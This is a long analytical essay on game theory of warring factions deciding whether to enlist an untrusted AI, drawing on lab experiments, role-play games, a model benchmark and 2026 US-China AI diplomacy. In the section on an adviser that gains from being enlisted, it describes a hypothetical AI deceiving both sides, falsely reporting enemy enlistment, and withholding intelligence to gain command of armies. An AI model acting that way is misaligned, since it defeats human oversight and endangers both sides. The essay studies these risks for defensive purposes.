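Political scientists say a leader is "gambling for resurrection" when he starts or prolongs a war with poor prospects because nothing else is likely to keep him in power. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat this as the problem of getting a head of state to act as his constituents wish when he knows far more than they do about a foreign intervention. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model leaders who need the loyalty of part of the group that decides whether they stay in office. That loyalty depends on how the conflict turns out, and needing it can affect how much risk a leader will take.

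When D is 2, the losing side in the table cares much more about avoiding a takeover than about avoiding defeat. It enlists the AI because the odds favour doing so, so it is not gambling in this sense. But a leader who expects to be executed after a defeat may consider a takeover no worse. For him D is 0, and enlisting alone is worthwhile up to a danger of 80%. For a winning leader with the same fear, it is worthwhile only up to 8.2%, because he is unlikely to be defeated.

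The generals who decide how much authority the AI gets may be under similar pressure. A commander whom the ruler blames for earlier defeats might need a quick victory to save his career. The public would have trouble noticing any of this because only a few officials would have seen the estimates of the danger.

In an ordinary war, a leader who gambles this way mostly risks his own country's soldiers. Here he also endangers the enemy, so the enemy has an unusual interest in what happens to him. The winning side gives up little by offering him safe exile, and if he believes the offer, his limit could fall from 80% towards the 16% that suits his country.

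### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gives some evidence on how people behave when they trail a rival. The experimenters recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. In each round, players chose to be safe and move forward one step, or to be unsafe and move forward one and a half. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units that round and the safe rival earned 0.6.

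After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2. Unsafe play risked a setback, in which the winner lost everything earned in the race. A winner who had been unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, compared with 64% when it was 10%. The experimenters had preregistered a prediction that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%. A player's taste for risk, which the experimenters measured with a choice among six gambles, did not predict unsafe play.

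The finding in the title comes from unplanned analyses. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again.

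The rival's last move was a much better predictor. In the simpler version of the analysis, a player whose rival had just been unsafe had more than twice the odds of being unsafe next. That fits the defensive reason for enlisting, but players may also have copied their rivals out of annoyance, or because they were learning from each other how the game works.

This experiment is weak evidence about factions losing a war, for two reasons. First, the experimenters did not choose who fell behind. Players fell behind by being safe while their rivals were not, so those who trailed may have differed from those who led. Second, only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who was certain to lose could be unsafe without risk. A losing faction that enlists an untrusted AI would still be exposed to the danger from it.

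### When one side thinks the AI is safe

Now suppose the factions are evenly matched but disagree about the AI. The north puts the chance of takeover at 20% and the south puts it at 5%. Both have a D of 2 and a w of 0.8, and both think one enlistment is enough to create the full danger.

By its own estimate, the south gets 0.66 by enlisting the AI alone and 0.50 under mutual restraint, so it enlists. If the north knows this, it enlists too, despite fearing the AI, because it gets 0 by enlisting and −0.24 by holding back. The south then expects only 0.375, so even though it is calm about the AI, it would have preferred mutual restraint. But a treaty would fail because the south would break it.

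In this example, the north would hold back only if it thought that a second enlistment would raise the chance of takeover from 20% to more than 29.6%. If the two risks were independent, the chance would be 36%. By holding back, the north would leave the south as the only side with an AI and would probably lose the war, even if it understood the danger better than the south did.

Honest mistakes about the danger can produce the same result. Suppose the true danger is 15%, enough for an assurance game, but each side's staff has a one in four chance of estimating it below 10.7%. If their errors are independent, there is a 44% chance that at least one staff makes that mistake, and one is enough to undo mutual restraint.

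The north therefore has a good reason to give its enemy its best evidence of the AI's faults. If both sides came to accept 12.5%, halfway between their estimates, they would be in an assurance game, though each would need to be 84% sure that the other would not enlist the AI. But a faction secretly planning to enlist alone would also want its enemy to fear the AI. The south should discount warnings it cannot check, so the north would do better to send tests that southern engineers can repeat on their own copy.

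A faction may not know whether its enemy is frightened or calm. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, analyse a game in which each leader alone knows how averse he is to a hawkish choice. Some leaders are hawkish and others dovish regardless of what they expect from the other side, while moderates match the choice they expect.

In an example with invented numbers, the cost of the hawkish action is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, being the more aggressive side is worth 20, and being caught out by an aggressor costs 60. A fifth of leaders, those with costs below 20, are committed hawks. A leader with a cost of 21 would prefer peace with a peaceful enemy, but a one in five chance of facing a hawk is enough to make him hawkish too. This raises the chance of facing a hawk, which makes leaders with higher costs hawkish in turn, much as in a global game,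 up to a cost of 33. A third of leaders therefore choose the hawkish action, although only a fifth wanted to from the start. If leaders who think the AI is safe are the committed hawks, a few of them can push a larger number of worried leaders into enlisting it.

### An adviser that gains from being enlisted

If both factions consult the AI before deciding whether to enlist it, it could influence what each believes. If it has aims of its own that need an army, it gains when a faction thinks it is safe. In an assurance game, it also gains when a faction thinks the enemy has already enlisted it.

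The AI may not have to change anyone's mind by much to be enlisted. Suppose a staff puts the danger at 20%, thinks one side's enlistment is enough to create it, and is 60% confident that the enemy is holding back. With the usual values, the staff needs only 48% confidence to refrain, so it does. The AI could tip it into enlisting by lowering its confidence to 47%, by lowering its estimate of the danger to 16%, or by lowering both, with confidence at 54% and the danger at 18%. A false report that the enemy has enlisted the AI might become true if the enemy notices the staff's response and enlists in turn.

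In Chicken, falsely telling a faction that its rival is enlisting the AI would make it hold back, so the AI would do better to tell each side that the other has decided not to enlist it.

Baliga and Sjöström find a related difference when they add a third party who can only send public messages. Everyone knows what this "extremist" wants, and he knows the private type of the leader on his own side. In games like the assurance game, a hawkish extremist can make both leaders more hawkish, and both would be better off without him. In games like Chicken, a hawkish extremist has no influence, but a dovish one can get his own side to back down.

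Their extremist is an imperfect stand-in for the AI. He wants his own leader to be aggressive and the other to be peaceful, so he sends the provocation only when his leader is the wavering type, which makes his message informative. An AI that only wanted both sides to enlist it would always send the most alarming message. Its advice would reveal nothing, so rational leaders should ignore it.

In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) ran a laboratory experiment in which a third player with private information and a stake in the outcome sent a public message to two players in conflict. The third players did not use their information strategically. Even so, hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely and dovish messages made them less likely, largely regardless of what the sender stood to gain. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that the message worked as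 a focal point, leading each player to expect the other to follow it. If so, two staffs could find it hard to ignore the AI's recommendation even if they know that the AI wants to be enlisted.

The AI could also argue its case in private. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which AI systems and people tried to persuade 6,923 participants in text conversations. In the first two, talking to an AI moved people's agreement with a British policy position by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved it by about 8. In another experiment, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

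The AIs' advantage seems to have come from how much they could say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues list an AI's auditors among the people a misaligned AI might try to persuade.

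A general staff should be harder to persuade than the study's participants. Its officers know the subject, and the AIs' advantage was somewhat smaller with people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). They can also argue with one another before deciding, and they have spies and satellites. The researchers instructed the AIs to persuade, so the results are not evidence that an AI would try to persuade an army to enlist it. The points are also on a scale of agreement about British policy, so they can't be read as changes in a staff's estimate of the probability that the enemy has enlisted the AI.

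Other differences favour the AI. The effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, but a faction needs to be persuaded only until it has enlisted the AI. Officers would also talk to the AI every day, whereas the participants typically talked for about 14 minutes. The greatest difference may be that the staff relies on the AI to read intercepted messages and satellite pictures, so it could leave out a reassuring report without having to win an argument.

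Limiting the AI to short, slow replies removed its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. A military staff could limit an AI adviser in the same way and ask people who don't use the AI to check its reports on the enemy. The staff would then have to plan the war at closer to human speed, while worrying that the enemy had not taken the same precautions.

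## Experiments that add a shared catastrophe to a dilemma

Economists have taken a prisoner's dilemma, added a disaster that would hit every player, and recorded whether people began to cooperate. Most of them had climate change in mind. The same experiment can't be run with two armies and a hostile AI.

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows in theory how a shared catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Cutting emissions is ordinarily a prisoner's dilemma, because each country pays for its own cuts while every country shares the benefit. But if disaster strikes every country unless their cuts add up to a known amount, a country that expects the others to do their share does best to do its own, because holding out would bring on the disaster. If it expects the others to do nothing, it still does best to do nothing. When nobody knows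 how much is enough, each country's share only slightly changes the chance of disaster, and the game is usually a prisoner's dilemma again.

### The same dilemma with and without a disaster

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, tested this on 300 students in Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding. The instructions didn't mention the climate.

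The first version had no disaster. In the second, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. The third had the same €15 loss, but after the students had bought their chips, a spinning wheel picked the number needed, anywhere from 100 to 200. The payoffs in the table follow from these rules. "Cooperating" means buying an equal share of the total that is best for the group, and "defecting" means buying nothing.

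| Version | All cooperate (R) | Defect alone (T) | Cooperate alone (S) | All defect (P) | Game | Average chips bought per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disaster | €35.00 | €35.50 | €30.50 | €31.00 | Prisoner's dilemma | 49 |
| Disaster below 150 chips | €32.50 | €22.75 | €10.75 | €16.00 | Assurance game | 151 |
| Disaster below an unknown number, 100 to 200 | €30.00 | €37.00 | €6.00 | €16.00 | Prisoner's dilemma | 77 |

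When the threshold was known, eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster. When it was unknown, nine groups bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the tenth reduced the chance only to 93%. Fear of an uncertain disaster led students to buy over 50% more chips than they did with no disaster, but no group avoided it.

The experiment in the second row is the best experimental support for the idea that shared danger can turn a dilemma into an assurance game. Groups that faced no disaster bought only about half the chips that would have been best for them. Most groups that faced a known disaster bought enough to avoid it, even though one defector in a group of ten could bring it on everyone. The conditions were also very favourable, since the students could talk first, had no quarrel with one another, and stood to lose €15.

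In another paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested 400 students and separated uncertainty about the threshold from uncertainty about the loss. All ten groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and none did when both were uncertain. The results for known and unknown thresholds match the other paper's, so the two papers probably share those sessions and do not confirm each other.

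The students also kept their promises less often when the threshold was unknown. With a known threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, and the two groups that failed each did so because one student fell far short of a pledge. With an unknown threshold and a fixed loss, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. The students said afterwards that they had made their proposals to get others to contribute. This roughly fits Aumann's argument about cheap talk by people who have decided to defect, and it is what Farrell and Rabin would expect of people in a prisoner's dilemma.

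Factions at war can have both kinds of doubt. They may not know how bad a takeover would be, which resembles not knowing the size of the loss. They may also not know how much power the AI would need to seize control, which resembles not knowing the threshold, at least if they can hand over their armies piece by piece. If both factions knew that the AI could take over once it commanded 1,000 drones in all, neither would give it the thousandth. If it might need anywhere from 500 to 50,000, one more squadron adds very little danger. With D at 2 and the war even, a squadron that raises a faction's chance of victory by one percentage point is worth handing over if it raises the chance of takeover by less than about 0.4 points. The same may be true of the next squadron, so the two sides could hand over everything without any single decision seeming reckless.

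### How much doubt is too much

In a third paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how precisely the students would have to know the threshold. If it could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also pays its buyer 5 cents. An expensive chip costs €1, so nobody should buy one. If the range is only 10 chips wide, the same chip cuts the chance by 10 points, which is worth €1.50, and buying it pays. The width at which a player breaks even is

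€15 / (€1.00 − €0.05) = 15.8 chips

Any wider range should produce a prisoner's dilemma, and any narrower range should produce an assurance game. The pair tested five ranges, all centred on 150, with ten groups of ten students for each.

| Where the threshold could lie | Predicted game | Groups that made sure of avoiding disaster | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
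| Exactly 150 | Assurance game | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Assurance game | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | Prisoner's dilemma | None | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that fell short still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the catastrophe. The range in the next row is only ten chips wider, but no group fully succeeded, much as the formula predicts.

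How precisely people must be able to locate a shared danger depends on how much they stand to lose. The break-even width of 15.8 chips, which requires locating the danger to within 3% or so, comes from a loss of €15. No estimate of an AI's powers is likely to be that precise. But if the students had stood to lose €150, the break-even width would have been 158 chips, and even the widest range in the table would have given them an assurance game. In theory, then, a faction that regards takeover as far worse than defeat could tolerate much more doubt about where the danger lies than these students could. The experiment doesn't test whether people would behave that way, because nobody in it had that much at stake.

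The students knew that every number in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which some groups didn't know the odds. Every group that knew the threshold succeeded. Groups that didn't know it generally did worse, and the paper reports that the harm was particularly severe when they didn't know the odds either. Factions facing an untrusted AI don't know the odds, and experts disagree about them.

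Players might also get better information only partway through the game. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people $40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 towards preventing a disaster that would take 90% of everyone's remaining money. Some groups knew that they needed $120 in total. Others knew only that the required total was between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups learned a narrower range, either $84 to $156 or $108 to $132.

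Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and it did not reliably prevent the disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues had expected that groups might already be too far behind to recover. Two armies would have a similar problem if they learned halfway through a war how little power their AIs needed, because each would have to take back control of units it already relied on.

### When disaster is only likely

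Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, varied the probability of the disaster and kept the threshold fixed, which is closer to changing p1. Groups of six had €40 each and ten rounds in which to raise €120. If a group fell short, its members lost all their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

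If everyone pays half, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps an average of €36 when the probability of catastrophe is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. The game is therefore an assurance game only at 90%. At 10% a group does better on average if nobody pays, and at 50% the average payoffs are equal.

People paid in more when the probability was high, but only half of the ten groups facing a 90% chance of loss reached the target. Many of the groups that failed fell just short. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out that this is the worst possible result, since those players had paid in and still faced the risk of loss. The failures at the lower probabilities are weak evidence about people's ability to cooperate, because those groups had no good reason to pay. In the online race experiment on unsafe AI development,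 by contrast, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference to how people played.

Barrett thinks the failures at 90% almost surely happened mainly because the players could see one another's payments but could not discuss them. An experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, supports him. For the first three rounds, the software made three poor players pay the maximum while three rich players paid nothing. Once the rich could choose, they still paid less. But in groups that could announce how much they meant to pay by the end, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor believed them, and the groups avoided disaster far more often.

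In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, players who could share their mood and expectations did better against a collective risk. Communication helped cooperative players keep going when the group was falling short, but it didn't change the behavior of genuine free riders. A faction whose leaders consider an AI takeover no worse than defeat by a rival would probably be as hard to influence.

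### Assurance games in the laboratory

The climate experiments show that people in an assurance game can still fail to coordinate on the cooperative outcome. Economists have studied this failure in games without a disaster since about 1990.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups of 14 to 16 students each pick a number from 1 to 7. A student earned more the higher the group's lowest number was, and less the further their own number was above it. Each student got $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1, but a student who picked 7 while somebody else picked 1 got only $0.10. In the first round, 31% picked 7. By the tenth, 72% were picking 1.

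When the same two students played each other repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs settled on 7. This result is encouraging for a two-sided war, where each faction has only one rival to worry about. But a student who guessed wrong lost about a dollar and could try again in the next round, while a faction that held back at the wrong moment might lose its army.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues reported in 1990 that players in coordination games usually reached an equilibrium, but not always the one that was best for both. Two years later, in *Communication in Coordination Games*, they tested a game in which two cooperators got 1,000 points each, anyone who defected got 800, and a lone cooperator got nothing. Cooperating therefore gave the higher expected score only if the other player was more than 80% likely to cooperate (the trust threshold). Without communication, almost everyone defected. When one player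 could announce an intention, both cooperated in about half the games. When both could, both cooperated in about nine out of ten.

That is a very large effect for non-binding messages, but the experiment isn't a fair test of Aumann's worry. A defector in this game gets 800 whatever the other player does, so nobody gains by lying. In the war, a faction that secretly enlists the AI gains a great deal if the enemy believes its promise not to.

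Risk dominance explains much, but not all, of the failure. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2021) combined eight earlier experiments with a new one. People cooperated more when cooperation was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to cooperate. Cooperation also rose as the trust threshold fell. So in the war where one enlistment is enough, restraint probably increases gradually with danger rather than jumping at 19.4%, where it becomes risk-dominant. A danger of 30% should produce more restraint than 20%, and 20% more than 15%.

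The penalty for guessing wrong also matters. Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) compared three games with the same 80% trust threshold but different penalties. Over 75 rounds, players moved towards the safe choice, defection, more consistently when the penalties were larger. A war that raised the penalty for every mistake in proportion would leave the trust threshold unchanged but might still make both sides abandon restraint sooner.

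### People playing governments

The role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* gives generals, allies and secrets a larger part than experiments in which students buy chips. Teams act as the United States, China and large technology companies racing to build AI that would transform society. In each turn, they commit to their moves without seeing anyone else's, and can keep some moves secret. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

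Several teams often finish their most advanced AI in the final turn. Each then rolls dice to decide whether its AI is safe, and one unsafe AI spoils the ending for everybody. The risks are independent, so a team that took the danger seriously might have had reason to stop even if its rival carried on, but the teams mostly raced.

Races often led to negotiations near the end, but under time pressure the two states usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Hastily drafted agreements often ended in cheating, followed by cyberattacks or military force in the closing minutes. Deception was common throughout. For example, a company might sign a treaty to stop advanced research until the safety work was complete, then continue the research in secret.

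Players had the best chances of a good ending when they recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years of game time, and then made treaties with strong verification. The facilitators also came to see guarantees of each state's autonomy as critical, and grew more accepting of China "winning" the race if such a guarantee was in place. This fits the model, in which a milder defeat weakens the temptation to move first.

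These players were unusually well informed. In at least 39 of the games, some participants worked on AI or its governance or were training to, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. The players still found cooperation hard, which suggests that knowing about the danger is not enough, though it could also mean that people playing a game want to win it.

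This evidence is fairly weak. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. Words such as "often" and "usually" reflect their experienced judgement. The game is also about building an AI, not enlisting one that already exists.

In all of these designs the danger is also passive. Disaster depends on a wheel or a pair of dice, not on an agent that could prefer one winner, offer deals or wait for a better moment. The experiments therefore test only how people respond to a hazard, and an untrusted AI may be harder to deal with. An experimenter could have a person play the source of danger, advising both players and earning money if either handed over control.

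### What language models choose

The AI can enter a real decision much earlier, as an adviser. *GT-HarmBench* gives some idea of what it might recommend. It used the language model GPT-5.1 to generate high-stakes scenarios and filter out the poor ones, then tested 15 models on the remaining 1,535, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The score was how often the models made the choice that was best for the two sides together.

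| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game (stag hunt) | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 models | 47% | 57% | 77% |

On average the models cooperated more in the assurance game than in the dilemma, as expected in theory, but individual models varied widely. Gemini 3 Flash behaved almost exactly as expected, defecting in the dilemma and cooperating in the assurance game. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated less often in the assurance game, even though cooperation there is in each side's own interest if it trusts the other. In the scenario about drones that kill without human confirmation, Grok 4.1 Fast advised the defence minister to accelerate, while Claude 4.5 Opus advised the limit. Newer models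 have since replaced most of these, so the spread between them is more informative than any one figure.

That spread matters to two factions taking advice from models because each has to guess what the other will do. Suppose the danger is 15% and one faction's enlistment is enough to create it, so that a faction must be 68% sure of its enemy's restraint. If the choice resembled the benchmark's assurance games, the faction could hold back when the enemy's leaders followed something like Gemini 3 Flash, but it should enlist if they followed DeepSeek V3.2. A faction that knew which model the enemy used could ask its own copy the enemy's question. The answer could supply some of the trust that enemies lack, provided the enemy's leaders followed the model's advice.

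How a staff presents the question also changes the answer. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models made the best joint choice about 11 percentage points less often. When they gave only the numbers, the models picked the self-interested choice in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. A staff that gave the AI a payoff table might get more aggressive advice than one that described its war in words.

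Two standard remedies, letting the models exchange messages before choosing and letting them sign contracts, improved results slightly overall but did harm in Chicken. Models that heard the other side would swerve often drove straight on. Messages raised the share of crashes from 6% to 26%, and contracts raised it to 38%. If a second enlistment adds most of the danger, as in Chicken, two factions that rely on AI advisers could be safer not announcing their restraint.

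The most effective remedy was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a choice to each player, which raised the rate of good joint choices by 31 percentage points. Two factions at war would find few neutral parties that both trust. An AI that both already use would have a conflict of interest as mediator, because it would be recommending whether to give itself an army.

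## Whether today's rivals hold the beliefs that restraint needs

Fear of an AI can restrain two rivals only if each believes that the danger is large, that the other side believes it too, and that the other side knows the fear is mutual. The United States and China are the obvious pair to check, because their leaders discussed the danger with each other in the autumn of 2026. The two countries are not at war, and their leaders mostly discussed building and releasing AI. But in November they also discussed whether to let machines decide on military action, which is close to enlistment.

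### What Washington and Beijing agreed

US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September, shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said they would resume "by November", while the State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November".

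Donald Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", a much broader use of the term than researchers'. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. The difference hardly matters for an exchange of views, but it would if the two sides tried to write a limit. A ban on superintelligence as researchers define it would not cover today's military systems, whereas Trump's definition would extend the ban to all AI, including spam filters.

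US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent set out his hopes for the dialogue on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would probably bring their estimates of the danger closer together, and each side would better understand what the other believed.

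The public results were more limited than that. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision an AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither government appears to have reported a separate November session of the dialogue. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

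Bessent's announcement is the closest thing in current diplomacy to a mutual promise not to enlist an AI, but it gives little assurance. The two governments left the agreement out of their written statements, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* observes that the Chinese foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention military systems. So the public evidence for China's promise is an American minister's interview. Trump and Xi know what they told each other, but the commanders who would have to keep the promise have no published text to follow.

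The wording is also vague. Bessent mentioned "any" military decision and then "major" actions, which are different limits. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. A general who signs off on a month-long campaign that an AI has planned and will run has kept a human involved, but he has also enlisted the AI. As in some of the climate experiments, there is no known threshold, so two armies that have never defined "major" could hand over a little more each month without either one clearly breaking its word.

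Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two American presidents from opposing parties have therefore reached some such understanding with Xi, which suggests that it does not depend on one leader. But the nuclear promise is fairly easy to keep, because a state with a secure arsenal gains little by letting an AI launch it. The temptation to hand decisions to AI is stronger in conventional operations. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. He also thinks that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

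### Which danger they fear

Only some of the dangers that governments see in AI give them a reason not to enlist it. Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the US should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), which at least covers AI takeover. In September he had also proposed that they jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). But fear of misuse can be a reason to arm, as it is in Aschenbrenner's case for racing.

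Trump's remarks about AI are mixed. At the summit he described it as "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Back in Washington he said, "Problem is, it may be too super." At the same press conference he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

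If that last remark applied to a war, w (the chance that a lone enlister wins) would be close to 1. With D (how much worse takeover is than defeat) at 2, a leader who believed the remark would be tempted to enlist the AI against a restrained enemy at any danger below about 16.7%. Trump has given no figure for the danger, but someone who calls a technology almost completely good probably doesn't think it has a one in six chance of seizing control.

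Bessent sees the danger as coming from China, and that fear is also a reason to arm. He told CNBC that "dangerous" Chinese models were behind AI-based attacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

He also said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A state can indeed race to build the best AI and still keep it out of the chain of command, but a lead in the race makes the leader's promise harder to believe. Suppose the sides are evenly matched without AI, and being the only side to enlist it would raise America's chance of victory to 95% but China's only to 65%. With D at 2, America would be tempted to break a mutual promise whenever the danger was below 15.3%, and China only when it was below 5.7%. At a danger of 10%, China would therefore be willing to keep the promise but would have good reason to doubt that America would.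 These percentages are invented, but Chinese planners can do the same calculation with their own estimates.

Each leader's position in the race also affects how much we can infer from his words. Trump says China is second, and Bessent thinks its chips are many years behind. Limits on the most advanced AI would therefore constrain America first, so Xi could call for them whether or not he feared losing control. Trump has reason to oppose such limits, so his worry that AI may be "too super" is stronger evidence of real concern than a similar remark from Xi would be. Still, he said it as an aside at a press conference, and he had told Fox News that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

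### Refusing to stop alone

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, pointed out that Trump spent September rejecting guardrails in public while the first talks with China were under way. He was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve America's lead, but in November he agreed to guardrails for "the two of us". This is how a player in an assurance game would talk, since such a player is willing to hold back only if the rival does too.

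Other American politicians speak as if they were in different games. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In the passage VOA quotes, she did not make this conditional on what China does, a position that makes sense if restraint is best whatever the rival does. Bessent's "We must stay ahead" would make sense in a prisoner's dilemma, or in an assurance game if he expected China to race.

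A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also propose joint guardrails, hoping that the other side would keep to them. Aumann's objection to nonbinding promises is especially strong against one this vague. Suppose a government that means to refrain would certainly make the Shenzhen promise, and a government that secretly plans to enlist its AI would make it nine times in ten. Someone who initially thought the other side 50% likely to refrain should then raise that estimate to only 53%. At a danger of 15% (with w at 0.8, D at 2, and one enlistment enough for a takeover), restraint requires 68% confidence that the other side will refrain. The promise could raise confidence that far only if fewer than half of the governments planning to enlist were willing to make it.

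So far neither side has offered a gesture that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to make. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. On 30 September, according to Frudd, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. None of this breaks the understanding, because such a command could keep an officer in charge of every drone, and a country can try to win the technology race without enlisting the AI. But all this would do little to reassure a Chinese officer trying to guess what America would do in a war.

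A law would be better evidence than an interview. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI, and neither has passed. If Congress made it illegal to put an AI in charge of major operations, a president who planned to do so would have to change the law or break it, and either could alert the enemy. A Chinese law would be a weaker signal, because no independent legislature or court could hold China's leaders to it.

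The incident channel could also let Washington tell Beijing that an American AI had attacked a Chinese network without orders, before the Chinese concluded that America had enlisted it. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so Washington would need to add something a liar would find hard to supply, such as the AI's logs or help in shutting the system down. Each genuine report would still make both sides more aware of the danger and show each that the other had noticed it. The attack on Hugging Face in July was public, but the military accidents that matter most would probably stay secret without such a channel.

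### Companies that share the fear

Heads of AI companies have admitted the danger more openly than the two presidents have. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Each could see the others' names and knew that they could see his, so the statement came about as close as a public document can to making their views common knowledge, or at least the views they were willing to state publicly.

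All three companies kept building more capable models. This could be because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, or because they are in an assurance game where each expects the others to keep building. Their conduct would look the same either way. They might also have signed without much fear, since signing required little of them.

An open letter earlier that year called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It drew over 30,000 signatures, including that of Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company a few months later. He may sincerely have wanted everyone to stop, and joined the race when they didn't. But he had no system as powerful as GPT-4 at the time, so a pause would have set him back less than OpenAI. As with Xi, a call for restraint from someone who is behind is weak evidence of how much he fears the AI.

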